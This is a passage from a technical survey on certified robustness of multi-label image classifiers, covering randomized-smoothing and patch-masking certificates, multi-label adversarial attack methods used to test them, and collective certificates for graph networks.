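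An image needs many such bounds, and all of them must hold. Jia and colleagues allow a total error probability of α = 0.001 per image and use the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of labels. With 20 labels, each bound may fail with probability at most 0.00005, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.001. The guarantee is therefore statistical, unlike the one for double masking, and it also depends on the software computing the bounds correctly.

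This caution lowers the bound more when the evaluator uses fewer copies. A label that appears on 460 of the 1,000 copies gets a lower bound of about 0.40. If it appeared on the same share of 10,000 copies, the bound would be 0.44.

Sampling also limits the radius that anyone can certify. Suppose that the base classifier outputs the same label on all 1,000 copies. With 20 labels, the lower bound is

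0.00005^(1/1000) ≈ 0.990

When k′ = k = 1, the other labels share at most the remaining 0.010, and the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.990) × σ, or about 2.33σ. With σ = 0.5, this is about 1.17. This limit would apply even to a base classifier that gave this answer on every input, which no attack could change. Cohen and colleagues point out that the limit rises very slowly with the number of copies. A hundred times as many would raise it from 1.17 to 1.86. With k = 3 and 1,000 copies, it is about 1.50, because three false labels would have to share the remaining 0.010. A certified score of zero beyond the limit is due to the number of copies and is not evidence that the classifier is weak.

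Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies to certify each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. Ordinary predictions need far fewer copies, and a prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. As with PatchDEMUX, the slow calculation is needed only for evaluation.

### Results on PASCAL VOC

Jia and colleagues evaluated MultiGuard on 500 randomly chosen test images from PASCAL VOC 2007. They trained the base classifier on noisy images and set σ = 0.5, k′ = 1 and k = 3. The table gives the certified scores at R = 0.5, the case R = σ from the worked example. The last column gives the average number of true labels certified per image, which is three times the certified precision.

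| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Certified labels per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% | 0.94 |
| Single-label method, applied to each true label | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% | 0.73 |
| MultiGuard without joint terms | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% | 0.71 |

MultiGuard's advantage over the single-label method it extends comes entirely from the joint terms. Without them, it does slightly worse. A likely reason is that the older method's formula, from Jia, Cao and colleagues, already considers rival labels jointly. Both of these weaker versions certify nothing in the worked example with k = 3.

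The certified precision of 31.3% is low partly because k = 3 caps precision at 1/3 on images with one true label. Such images are probably common in the test set. Jia and colleagues count an average of 2.5 objects per image, but several objects can share a label. Recall is 66.4% with fewer than one certified label per image on average, which suggests that many images have only one or two distinct labels. Recall is more informative here, although it is of little use to someone who wants few false labels.

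The reported scores have no error bars, on the grounds that the results come with formal guarantees. Those guarantees cover each image but not the choice of 500 images out of 4,952. Since recall lies between 0 and 1 on every image, the standard error of its average is at most about 2 points. The lead of almost 15 points over the single-label method is therefore too large to come from the choice of images.

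These scores are not comparable with PatchDEMUX's on the same dataset. The two methods assume different threat models, and PatchDEMUX applies a threshold instead of a fixed k. MultiGuard also averages its scores over images, whereas PatchDEMUX pools the counts.

The settings also influence the certified scores:

- A larger k′ improves the scores at R = 0 but makes them fall faster as R grows. On an image with one true label, k′ = 3 forces the base classifier to output at least two false labels on every noisy copy, which gives those labels a head start. With k′ = 1, on the other hand, several true labels have to compete for a single place.
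- A larger k raises certified recall. It lowers precision without an attack, but precision then falls more slowly as R grows.
- A larger σ lowers the scores without an attack and preserves more of them at large radii, as on ImageNet.
- Training on noisy images substantially improves the certified scores, presumably because the base classifier then gives more consistent answers on the noisy copies.

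Jia and colleagues ran no attack on MultiGuard and report only certified scores, in both the main text and the appendix, so the gap between these and scores under attack is unknown. The lack of a tightness proof is another reason to expect the certified scores to be somewhat loose. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius follows from the same probabilities in single-label smoothing, and Jia, Cao and colleagues proved the same for a single label among the top k. The MultiGuard paper has no such proof for several labels, so a better theorem might certify more true labels from the same votes.

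### Smoothing other sets of outputs

Later work has applied smoothing to other tasks with many outputs. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies each pixel of an attribution map, which shows how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is closer to MultiGuard. It protects 30-bit watermarks hidden in AI-generated images and treats each bit as a label that applies if the bit is 1. Both k′ and k are set to the number of ones in the watermark.

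In that setting, a false label replaces every true label that is lost, which makes two bits wrong. Suppose 15 of the 30 bits are ones and the theorem certifies 13 of them. An attack can then remove at most two true labels and add at most two false ones, so at least 26 of the 30 bits (87%) remain correct, which is above the 83% that the detector requires to recognize the watermark.

Jiang and colleagues compared this approach with two others. One takes a separate majority vote on each bit, much as PatchDEMUX splits a multi-label task into yes-or-no questions. The other computes the share of correct bits on each noisy copy and takes the median. The median gave the best certified results because, according to Jiang and colleagues, it accounts for correlations between bits. They ran attacks on the median version but not on the multi-label one.

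This suggests that MultiGuard's joint terms capture only part of what the outputs have in common. But a multi-label classifier can't use the median in the same way. The watermark detector has the correct bits and needs only one number, their agreement with the decoded bits. A classifier in use has to give its user a set of labels, without access to the true ones. An evaluator could certify the median recall over noisy copies of a test image, but that number would not describe any set of labels the user receives.

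## The case for attacking certified classifiers, and how multi-label attacks work

Neither PatchDEMUX nor MultiGuard has a score measured under attack, so readers cannot tell how much a low certified score is due to a weak model and how much to a weak proof. Advocates of attacking certified classifiers argue that not knowing this affects practical decisions.

If an attack lowers recall almost to the certified floor, the developers should improve the model. If recall stays far above the floor under the strongest available attacks, they might gain more from a tighter proof. A successful attack also shows which labels fail, and developers can inspect the altered image or train on it.

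### A disagreement between certificates and attacks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, measured robustness with both certificates and attacks, and concluded that certificates "cannot replace" attacks at the current stage. They studied networks that classify each node of a graph partly from its neighbours. One of their datasets, Cora, consists of 2,485 scientific papers linked by citations, and the network assigns each paper to one of seven fields. This is a single-label task, but the argument does not depend on that.

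The attacker adds or removes citations. Zhu and colleagues computed the certificates with a form of randomized smoothing that adds and deletes links at random. Their certified measure is the sum, over all attack sizes, of the share of papers whose correct classification is provably safe. They measured attacked accuracy by running Nettack, which alters the links of one chosen paper at a time, against the trained networks.

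| Network, Cora | Certified measure | Accuracy under Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 10.11 | 67.8% |
| GPR-GNN | 4.42 | 29.4% |
| FAGCN | 4.30 | 38.9% |
| H2GCN | 3.96 | 45.6% |
| GraphSAGE | 2.16 | 44.4% |
| CPGNN | 1.87 | 52.2% |
| GAT | 1.61 | 12.2% |
| GCN | 1.40 | 23.9% |

Both measures rank the same network best and the same two worst, but they rank the five in between in nearly opposite orders. Accuracy varied by several points between sets of target papers, so small differences mean little, but the 23-point gap between GPR-GNN and CPGNN is harder to attribute to that variation.

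Zhu and colleagues suggest several reasons. Nettack could change as many links as the target paper had, while most of the networks had an average certified radius of less than one added link. Nettack also almost always added links, which are harder to certify against than deletions. The attacks targeted the base networks, which the certificates for the smoothed networks did not cover. A node without a certificate may also still be robust.

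The design of the comparison created the mismatches in attack size and model, and a test that matched both might remove much of the disagreement. The table therefore does not show that certificates rank systems wrongly within their own threat model. The last reason would still apply in a perfectly matched test, and it is the one that supports running attacks. The mismatches also matter for attackers, because a base classifier's score under attack is not an upper bound on the smoothed classifier's score.

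### What a multi-label attacker has to choose

In single-label classification, any change of label is an error, so an attacker can push the correct label's score down until another label scores higher. A multi-label attacker has to decide which labels to change, and even with 20 labels there are about a million non-empty sets to flip.

*Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker's goal with two sets of labels. The attacker wants to flip every label in set A and keep every label in set B, and does not care about the rest. With 20 labels, there are about 3.5 billion possible goals.

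An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion has reason to keep some labels. Yang, Han and Zhang, in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, give the example of phone software for stalking. Its makers want to hide a label such as "records calls remotely" but are happy to keep "tracks location", because the program can then pass as a parental control.

Attacks with different goals also lower different metrics. Under the threshold rule, hiding the dog in the street photograph lowers recall from 1 to 2/3 and leaves precision at 1. Adding "truck" lowers precision to 3/4 and leaves recall at 1. Swapping "dog" for "truck" lowers both to 2/3. Under the top-k rule, only a swap can change the output.

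Labels are also correlated, so an attack on one tends to change the predictions for others. This can help an attacker who wants as many errors as possible, but it makes changing only specific labels harder.

### Flipping a chosen set of labels

Song and colleagues look for the smallest perturbation r that flips the labels in A and keeps those in B. Their most direct method, ML-CW, turns these conditions into penalties and minimizes

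‖r‖ + λ × Σ max(0, d_i)

Here d_i measures how far the score of label i is from the side of the cut-off that the attacker wants. Once a label has the value the attacker wants, its penalty is zero, and the optimization can focus on the other labels. A larger λ puts more weight on changing the labels and less on keeping the perturbation small. ML-CW tries ten values of λ and takes up to 1,000 steps for each.

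ML-DP replaces each score with a linear approximation, solves for a small change that would meet all the conditions, applies it and repeats. Two other methods, Rank I and Rank II, change the order of the labels instead of comparing scores with a cut-off. Song and colleagues also tested one-step attacks, which calculate the gradient once and adjust every pixel accordingly.

The test below used 1,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2007 for which the classifier predicted all 20 labels correctly. On each image, the attacker tried to remove one true label, add one false label and keep the other 18. The last column gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255.

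| Attack | Target labels not flipped | Other labels changed | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step (gradient sign) | 90% | 0.6% | 5.9 |
| ML-DP | 71% | 0.8% | 11.1 |
| Rank I | 19% | 4.2% | 3.2 |
| ML-CW | 5% | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| Rank II | 0% | 0.6% | 5.2 |

ML-CW flips 95% of the target labels while changing the image less than half as much as the one-step attack does. An evaluator who ran only the one-step attack would conclude that the classifier resists nine attempts in ten.

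The best attack also depends on the goal. When the attacker tried to flip all 20 labels, ML-CW failed on 55% of them on VOC 2007 but on only 5% on VOC 2012. The two classifiers had the same design and similar accuracy, and the perturbations were similar in size, so the difference may come more from the optimization than from the classifiers' robustness.

The Rank I attack can achieve its ranking goal without removing the target label from the classifier's output. Song and colleagues used it to try to remove "person" from 100 images that also had other labels. The attack stopped once "person" ranked below the other true labels, with a typical change of only 0.14. The score for "person" usually remained above the cut-off, so the classifier still reported a person in 98 of the 100 images. Rank II, which also pushes "person" below the absent labels, removed it from all 100.

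### Conflicts between labels

*Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to handle the conditions, a linear-programming attack by Zhou and colleagues. The attack approximates each label's loss by a straight line, as ML-DP does with the scores. A standard solver then finds the perturbation that satisfies all the conditions while keeping the largest change to any pixel value as small as possible.

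The conditions can contradict each other. Suppose "vehicle" has a score of 2 and "car" a score of 1, the cut-off is 0, and every perturbation near this image changes both scores by the same amount t. To remove "vehicle" and keep "car", the attacker needs t below −2 and above −1. No such t exists, so the solver returns nothing. A larger perturbation might still succeed where the straight-line approximation is inaccurate, or the attacker could drop the condition on "car".

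*Semantic Aware Multi Label Adversarial Attacks* reports how often this linear-programming attack succeeded on PASCAL VOC when it could change each pixel value by at most 1% of the brightness range. With a single target label, it succeeded on 56%, 16% and 19% of images for three classifiers. A plain gradient attack that ignored the other labels succeeded on at least 99.7%. When the linear-programming attack succeeded, it changed very few unrelated labels.

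Adding a second loss that penalizes changes to the other labels is less rigid, but the gradients of the two losses often point in nearly opposite directions, so their updates partly cancel. This is probably because the classifier has learned correlations between labels. On OpenImages, a dataset with 9,600 labels, an attack with two such losses became much less successful as the number of target labels grew.

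The paper's own method removes the conflict by projection. At each step, it calculates the direction that best changes the target labels and the direction that most affects the others. It then subtracts from the first direction its component along the second. Suppose the input has only two pixel values, the best step for the target labels is (4, 3), and the loss on the other labels rises fastest along (1, 0). The projected step is (0, 3), which still advances the attack and, for small steps, leaves the loss on the other labels unchanged.

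The method also adds related labels to the target set, so that hiding "vehicle" hides "car" too. The table gives the results for one target label and the ML-GCN classifier, with the same 1% limit. An output is consistent if it respects the label hierarchy.

| Attack, PASCAL VOC | Successful | Successful and consistent | Unrelated labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores other labels | 100% | 75.5% | 4.9% |
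| Second loss protects other labels | 99.9% | 68.9% | 3.0% |
| Linear programming | 56.1% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Projection with related labels | 100% | 99.4% | 2.7% |

A certificate covers every input in the threat model, including those that produce inconsistent labels, such as "car" without "vehicle". A condition that protects other labels rules out some of these inputs and can only weaken the attack, so an evaluator who wants the lowest possible recall should let all the other labels change. Attacks that keep the labels consistent are more useful for estimating what a careful attacker would do against a system that checks its outputs.

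### Searching for the labels that fail

In all these methods, the attacker names the target labels in advance. Yang and colleagues instead ask how many labels a perturbation of limited size can flip. Answering exactly would require searching through sets of labels, and the problem is NP-hard, so it is at least as difficult as the NP-complete problems involved in exact verification.

They use a greedy search, which builds up the set one label at a time. For each label not yet in the set, it estimates the distance to the cut-off:

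distance = |score − cut-off| / size of the score's gradient

In the street photograph, suppose the score for "person" is 2 above the cut-off with a gradient of size 10, while the score for "dog" is 0.5 above it with a gradient of size 1. Dividing each margin by its gradient size gives distances of 0.2 and 0.5, so "person" is the easier target even though its score is higher. The search adds "person" to the set, attacks every label in the set, and recalculates the distances at the altered image. It stops when the perturbation exceeds the limit.

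A more thorough version runs a separate attack for every candidate label. To build a set of five from 20 labels, it needs 94 attacks, whereas the shortcut needs four. On four datasets, including two image datasets, Yang and colleagues found that the shortcut flipped about as many labels as the thorough version, or more. Both flipped many more labels than three simpler strategies, especially when the limit was tight.

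One of the simpler strategies moves the image in whichever direction most increases the total loss. Yang and colleagues explain that it does badly because it keeps pushing labels that are already wrong further from the cut-off, which raises the loss but not the number of errors. This matters for any evaluation that uses the training loss as its attack objective.

In theory, the greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least a quarter of the best possible value of an objective that counts flipped labels and subtracts a penalty for the perturbation. If this held in practice, four times the result would be an upper limit on what any attack could achieve, which would amount to a certificate. But the objective depends on the smallest perturbation that flips a given set of labels, and Yang and colleagues estimate that perturbation with projected gradient descent, which may miss it. So the number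 of flipped labels remains a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do.

Liu and colleagues considered an attacker who wants the classifier to output as many labels as possible, the opposite extreme to hiding them all. They compared nine attacks on two classifiers and four datasets, and counted how often each attack raised the number of output labels to a given level. Attacks that take many small steps did much better than one-step attacks. For some combinations of classifier and dataset, a few attacks made the classifier output every label in the dataset.

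Such an output has a recall of 1, so an evaluator who reported only recall would not notice the attack.

All these results predate 2025 and involve classifiers without certificates. They show how the methods work and how much their strength varies, but they do not bound the scores of PatchDEMUX or MultiGuard.

### Matching the attack to the certified score

An attacked score is an upper bound on the worst-case score only for the system, threat model and metric under attack. The published success rates differ from the certified scores in all three. For example, MultiGuard's certified scores in the previous section were for an l2 norm of 0.5. On a 224 by 224 colour image, ML-CW's typical change of 2.4 per value gives an l2 norm of about 3.7, and changing every value by 1% gives 3.9.

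An attack's success rate also differs from recall under attack. *Semantic Aware Multi Label Adversarial Attacks* counts an attack as successful only if every target label flips, but recall falls when any true label disappears. Song and colleagues left out images on which the classifier had made a mistake, whereas a certified score covers the whole test set.

The metric determines how much weight the attack should give to each kind of error. Let P be precision pooled over the test set. Adding one false label lowers P by about P/N, where N is the total number of labels in the output, while removing one true label lowers it by about (1 − P)/N. If P is 0.9, adding a false label therefore lowers precision nine times as much as removing a true one. By contrast, removing a true label always lowers F1 at least as much as adding a false one, so an attack that minimizes F1 may be a poor test of certified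 precision.

**True labels in the top k.** MultiGuard certifies that at least e true labels remain among the k outputs. Liu and colleagues mention one attack designed for top-k classifiers, TkML-AP by Hu and colleagues. A loss that fits the certificate follows from the definition of the top k:

margin(e) = (e-th highest score among the true labels) − ((k − e + 1)-th highest score among the false labels)

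If the margin is negative, at least k − e + 1 false labels rank above the e-th true label. These false labels and the e − 1 higher-ranked true labels fill all k places, so the output contains fewer than e true labels. The attacker therefore minimizes the margin.

Suppose that k is 3 and that the street photograph has these scores: "person" 0.9, "bicycle" 0.6, "dog" 0.5, "truck" 0.4, "cat" 0.3 and "car" 0.1. The output contains all three true labels, "person", "bicycle" and "dog". To remove one, the attacker must close the margin of 0.1 between "dog" and "truck". To remove two, the attacker must close the margin of 0.3 between "bicycle" and "cat", and to remove all three, the margin of 0.8 between "person" and "car". These pairs can change during the attack, so the attacker must re-sort the scores at each step. Lowering "person" from 0.9 to 0.6 would reduce the total score of the true labels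 but would not change the output.

The certificate reduces the attacker's work. If it guarantees that at least one of an image's three true labels will stay in the prediction, the attacker need not try to remove all three. If an attack removes two, the number left matches the guarantee, so the worst case for that image is known.

The attack must also target the smoothed classifier, whose scores are shares of votes over noisy copies of the image. A small change to the image usually alters none of the 1,000 votes, so the gradient of the vote count is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. An attack that fails for this reason is not evidence of robustness. The attacker can instead average the base classifier's continuous scores over many noisy copies and follow the gradient of that average. The evaluator then runs the real vote on the altered image with fresh noise, and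 counts the attack only if it succeeds under that vote.

**Labels behind a patch defense.** Against PatchDEMUX, the attacker chooses both the position and the contents of the patch. A patch 32 pixels wide has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions on a 224 × 224 image, but the runs from the certification procedure can rule out many of them. Suppose a mask covers the patch completely and, on the clean image, the classifier detects the dog under this mask combined with each of the 36 masks. Then no patch in that position can hide the dog, for the same reasons as in the double-masking proof.

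The attacker should therefore search only positions where every covering mask has at least one partner with which it hides the dog. In such a position, a suitable loss is

Σ max(0, score of "dog" on the masked copy − cut-off + small margin)

The sum runs over the masks that leave at least part of the patch visible. When it reaches zero, the classifier misses the dog on all those copies. Only the minority of masks that cover the whole patch can still give the right answer, and each of them fails the second round because one of the second masks paired with it hides the dog. The defense then outputs the majority answer, which omits "dog".

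To add a false label, the attacker reverses the sign of the loss and pushes the label's score above the cut-off. To lower recall as far as possible, the attacker designs one shared patch using the summed losses of all the true labels that lack a certificate. Certified labels are left out because no patch can remove them. A patch designed against the network without masks would test a different system.

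This attack is slow. If each run takes 31 milliseconds, as for the undefended network, 1,000 steps with 36 masked copies take about 19 minutes for one position on one image, not counting the gradient calculations. An evaluator may have to attack only a random sample of images and a selection of positions. The certified score used for comparison must then come from the same sample.

### What a strong evaluation requires

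Supporters of certificates reply that a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, and the results above confirm this. The one-step attack left 90% of the target labels in place and the linear-programming attack failed on 84% of images for one classifier, although other attacks almost always succeeded in both settings. The nine attacks that Liu and colleagues compared would be a weak test of PatchDEMUX or MultiGuard if run unchanged, because the attacks' designers did not know about the masks or the vote.

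A strong evaluation starts with the defended system's code and an objective that falls whenever the certified metric falls. It uses many steps and several random starting points, because a single run can get stuck. It also uses more than one loss, since the best attack in one of Song and colleagues' tests was not the best in another. For recall, the evaluator keeps the most damaging result from any attack on each image.

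Some failures of an attack are easy to detect. If the attacker may replace the entire image, recall should fall to almost zero; otherwise the attack is broken. Allowing a larger perturbation should never make a working attack less successful. If doubling the number of steps still lowers the score noticeably, the attack has not converged. Passing these checks does not prove that an attack is the best possible one, but if an attack fails any of them, its results should not count as evidence of robustness.

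The objection also applies less to certified classifiers than to the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke. Those defenses had no certified lower bound, so results from a weak attack could overstate their robustness by any amount. If an attack on PatchDEMUX brought average precision down to 75, the worst case could be at most about 30 points lower, because the certificate guarantees 44.9.

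## Labels attacked one at a time and labels attacked together

The attacker has to produce one altered image, and the classifier predicts all the labels from that image. An evaluator who treats each label separately and adds up the results ignores this constraint, and can get the total wrong even with a sound certificate and a strong attack for every label. The certificate is looser than it needs to be, and the attacked score may be invalid.

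### Errors in opposite directions

Suppose that for each of the three true labels in the street photograph, some patch makes the classifier miss it, but no patch makes it miss two of them. The worst-case recall is then 2/3. A certificate that checks each label separately cannot certify any of them, because each one is vulnerable. Certified recall is therefore 0, a valid but very loose lower bound.

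In symbols, let keep_i(x′) be 1 if the classifier still outputs true label i on the altered image x′, and 0 if it does not. Then

Σ_i min keep_i(x′) ≤ min Σ_i keep_i(x′)

where each minimum runs over all the inputs that the threat model allows. On the left, every label has its own minimum, so the attacker may use a different image against each label. On the right, the attacker must use the same image against all of them. In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2.

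The opposite error occurs when an evaluator runs a separate attack on each label and adds up the successes. All three attacks succeed, so the evaluator reports an attacked recall of 0, although no single image gives that result. An attacked score should be an upper bound on the worst-case score, but this one is below the worst-case score. It could even be below a sound certified score, which might lead readers to conclude that the certificate was wrong.

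The evaluator can correct this with little computation by running the classifier on each of the three altered images and counting all the labels each time. The result to report is the lowest recall, which is 2/3 here. A stronger evaluation attacks several labels at once, as in the greedy search by Yang and colleagues, who count only the labels that one perturbation flips. The same caution applies to published success rates. The plain gradient attack in the previous section succeeded on at least 99.7% of images when it had one target label, but this does not mean it could have reduced recall to almost zero.

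### One patch in one place

PatchDEMUX's basic procedure certifies each label separately. The tighter procedure, which Jacob and colleagues call location-aware certification, uses the fact that a single patch can be in only one place. In their example, a photograph shows a dog, a bicycle and people. The basic procedure certifies none of the three labels, so certified recall is 0. However, "dog" and "bicycle" are vulnerable only to a patch in the bottom left corner, and "people" only to one near the top.

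The location-aware procedure records where each label is vulnerable and adds up the results for each location:

| Label | Patch at bottom left | Patch near the top | Patch elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | vulnerable | safe | safe |
| Bicycle | vulnerable | safe | safe |
| People | safe | vulnerable | safe |
| Labels at risk | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The attacker's best location is the bottom left, where a patch puts two true labels at risk. The classifier therefore still predicts at least one of the three true labels under any patch, and certified recall rises from 0 to 1/3. The procedure treats false labels the same way, by finding the location where a patch could add the most of them.

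With double masking, the procedure can keep one entry for each of the 36 masks instead of testing every patch position. Each entry covers all the patches that fit inside its mask. If the classifier gives the wrong answer for a label under some pair of masks, the procedure flags both masks as vulnerable for that label. If a mask has no flag for a label, no patch inside that mask can change the defense's answer for the label.

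On MS-COCO, location-aware certification raises certified average precision by about 3 points for the vision transformer, with or without extra training on masked images, and by 2.7 points for the ResNet. On PASCAL VOC the gain is only 1.1 points. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the procedure helps most when the separate bounds are weak. It also needs at least two vulnerable labels of the same kind in one image, either true labels that a patch might remove or false ones that it might add. This is probably less common with the 20 possible labels in PASCAL VOC than with the 80 in MS-COCO.

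The gain depends on the attacker having only one patch. With two, the attacker could put one at the bottom left and the other near the top, and all three labels would be at risk again. The basic procedure can handle several patches if the underlying single-label defense can.

### The cost of pairing two locations

The published location-aware score also favors the attacker by assuming two worst cases at once, the location that endangers the most true labels and the location that could add the most false ones. Jacob and colleagues point out that these locations may differ, so the combined worst case is "not necessarily realizable".

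They also calculated certified bounds for the vision transformer on MS-COCO against two attackers, each of whom must choose one location for a 2% patch. The false-negative attacker chooses the location that endangers the most true labels and breaks ties by choosing the one that could add the most false labels. The false-positive attacker reverses these priorities.

| Certified bound | Precision at 25% recall | Precision at 50% recall | Precision at 75% recall | Average precision |
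|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each label separately | 95.4 | 51.0 | 22.7 | 41.763 |
| Combined worst case | 95.7 | 56.0 | 26.4 | 44.902 |
| False-negative attacker | 96.0 | 58.2 | 27.2 | 45.951 |
| False-positive attacker | 95.7 | 62.1 | 33.1 | 49.474 |

The false-positive attacker is weaker overall. Jacob and colleagues explain that false negatives lower both precision and recall, whereas false positives leave recall unchanged.

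The table also shows that pairing two locations lowers the certified average precision by at most 1.05 points, although the difference reaches 2.1 points of precision at 50% recall. The most damaging attacker limited to one location per image can do no more damage than the combined worst case, and does at least as much as the false-negative attacker, who also uses one location. The bound for a single location must therefore lie between 44.902 and 45.951.

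The defended classifier has an average precision of 85.3 without an attack. Even if the proof accounted for location perfectly, the certified score would be below 46, almost 40 points lower. Some of that difference may be real vulnerability, but any substantial looseness in the bound must come from other parts of the proof.

One likely source is the double-masking check, which assumes that the attacker controls the classifier's answer on every masked copy where any part of the patch is visible. Suppose no single mask hides the dog, but one pair of masks does. Both masks are then flagged, and under the certificate, a patch anywhere inside either one might remove "dog", even if it does not touch the dog. To succeed, such a patch would have to make the network miss the dog on many masked copies where at least part of the dog is visible, and perhaps no patch can. The pseudocode therefore describes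 an input that fails the check as only "possibly vulnerable".

Location-aware certification cannot help if the dog is small enough for a single mask to hide. The classifier misses the dog under that mask combined with any other, so all 36 masks receive a flag. This is a real failure rather than a sign of a loose proof, because the defense then outputs "no dog" even when there is no patch. The example with the dog, bicycle and people works only if no single mask can hide any of the objects, although two masks together can. MS-COCO has many small objects, which probably helps explain why the gain is only 3 points.

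The certificate still allows the attacker a different patch for each label, as long as the patches fit inside the same mask. On an image 224 pixels wide, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels can occupy 33 × 33 = 1,089 positions within one mask. Hiding the dog may require a different position and pattern from hiding the bicycle. The procedure counts both labels as lost without checking whether one patch can hide both. An attack that optimizes a single patch against both labels would test this.

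### Dividing a limited budget

A collective certificate counts how many outputs one perturbation can change at once. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023), which first appeared in 2021, developed the first one. Its main application is a model that classifies every node of a graph, such as every paper in a citation network. Each node gets only one label, but the problem has the same form as multi-label classification because the classifier produces many outputs from one shared input.

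The method exploits locality, meaning each output depends on only part of the input. In a two-layer network, a paper's predicted field depends only on papers at most two citations away. An attacker who wants to change predictions across the whole graph must therefore divide a limited number of changes among neighbourhoods.

Suppose that the attacker may delete up to r attributes, such as words recorded for a paper. An existing certificate first gives, for each paper n, the smallest number of deletions p_n at which it can no longer guarantee the prediction. The collective certificate then solves this problem:

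minimize (number of papers) − Σ t_n

subject to (deletions in the neighbourhood of n) ≥ p_n × t_n for every n

and total deletions ≤ r

The variable t_n is 1 if the attacker uses enough of the budget near paper n to defeat its certificate, and 0 otherwise. The program searches for the division of the budget that leaves the fewest certified predictions, and this minimum is the guarantee.

In one example, an attacker can make 20 deletions across ten papers whose neighbourhoods don't overlap, each with p_n = 8. Every paper fails when certified separately, since 20 is more than 8. But the attacker has enough deletions to defeat only two certificates, so at least eight of the ten predictions are safe. If all ten predictions depended on the same words, the same eight deletions might change them all, and the collective certificate would guarantee nothing.

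The program is slow to solve exactly on large graphs, so Schuchardt and colleagues let t_n take any value between 0 and 1, which allows the attacker to partially defeat a certificate. This keeps the guarantee sound but can weaken it. In the first version of the example, the attacker could defeat 20/8 = 2.5 certificates, leaving 7.5 papers. The true number of papers must be whole, so the guarantee is still eight.

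On Citeseer, a graph of 2,110 papers, the collective certificate raised the average certifiable radius from 7.18 to 351.73 attribute deletions. This average weights each budget by the share of papers certified at that budget. The calculation took 0.29 seconds once the separate certificates were ready. With a different base certificate and attribute additions instead of deletions, the radius rose from 17.12 to 971.36. The gains are very large, but 352 deletions amount to about one for every six papers. Much of the gain comes from having thousands of outputs spread over a large input, a condition that a photograph with three true labels does not meet.

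Certifying outputs together can also change which system or dataset looks most robust. The separate certificates gave their best results on the citation graph Cora, while the collective certificate gave its best on another citation graph, PubMed. Schuchardt and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the graphs, which only the collective certificate uses.

Later studies have found the same pattern with other certificates. In *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024), separate certificates covered no Citeseer nodes once the budget exceeded 150 changes, while the collective certificate still covered some at 1,000. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) considers an attacker who adds fake nodes. With 140 fake nodes on Citeseer, two versions of a collective certificate covered 73.0% and 81.2% of nodes, and separate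 certificates covered none. But with few fake nodes, the collective certificates did no better than the separate ones, so an evaluator can compute both and report the higher bound.

One possible reason for the weak results at small budgets is that the simplified program counts partial attacks. Suppose that ten predictions depend on the same words, that defeating any of their certificates takes eight deletions, and that the attacker can make only seven. The separate method certifies all ten predictions. The simplified program counts each as seven-eighths defeated and guarantees only 1.25 of them, or two after rounding up.

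What a single attack can do at once also matters across a test set. An attacker who alters test images can choose a new perturbation for each one, so an evaluator may add up the results over images. Someone who tampers with the training data must choose one set of changes, which affects every test input. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) therefore calculates how many test predictions stay unchanged under any single set of altered training labels. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) likewise limits the attacker to one set of poisoned examples for a whole group of test inputs, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the approach to the words that a language model generates.

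### Different noise for different outputs

Most image classifiers have no strict locality, because every output can depend on every pixel, so combining ordinary smoothing certificates gains nothing. If the certified radius is 0.3 for "dog" and 0.35 for "bicycle", a perturbation of size 0.4 exceeds both, whatever its direction. The collective count is the same as the separate one because the perturbation that removes "dog" may be quite different from the one that removes "bicycle", but this can't be determined from the two radii.

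Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, address this problem with what they call soft locality. An output is softly local if it can depend on the whole input but relies mainly on some parts of it. Their method adds little noise to the parts that matter most for an output and more noise elsewhere. The resulting certificate holds for every perturbation that satisfies

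Σ (change to pixel value d)² / (noise level at d)² < (Φ⁻¹(q))²

where q is the probability of the predicted output under noise. Changes in a noisy region count for less, so the certificate records where an output is sensitive as well as how robust it is.

For example, suppose the dog is in the left half of a photograph and the bicycle is in the right half. The noise level for "dog" is 0.25 on the left and 1 on the right, and the levels are reversed for "bicycle". Both labels have q = 0.9, so the right side of the inequality is 1.64. The size of an attack is measured by the sum of the squared changes. Defeating the certificate for "dog" alone requires a sum of 1.64/16 = 0.103, with all the changes in the left half. Defeating both certificates requires 2 × 1.64/17 = 0.193, divided equally between the halves. An attacker limited to an l2 norm of 0.4 can reach a sum of 0.16, which is enough to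 defeat either certificate but not both. The collective certificate therefore guarantees one of the two labels, while the separate certificates guarantee neither. If the noise level were 0.25 everywhere and q were the same, the collective certificate would also guarantee neither label.

The benefit depends on the classifier still recognizing the dog when the other half of the image is very noisy. If it could also recognize the dog with strong noise across the whole image, ordinary smoothing at that noise level would give a better certificate.

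Schuchardt and colleagues tested the method on image segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel. They used 100 images from PASCAL VOC and divided each into a grid of 15 cells, with a separate noise pattern for the pixels in each cell. In one configuration, the separate certificates covered no perturbation larger than 0.45, but combining them extended the limit to 1.15.

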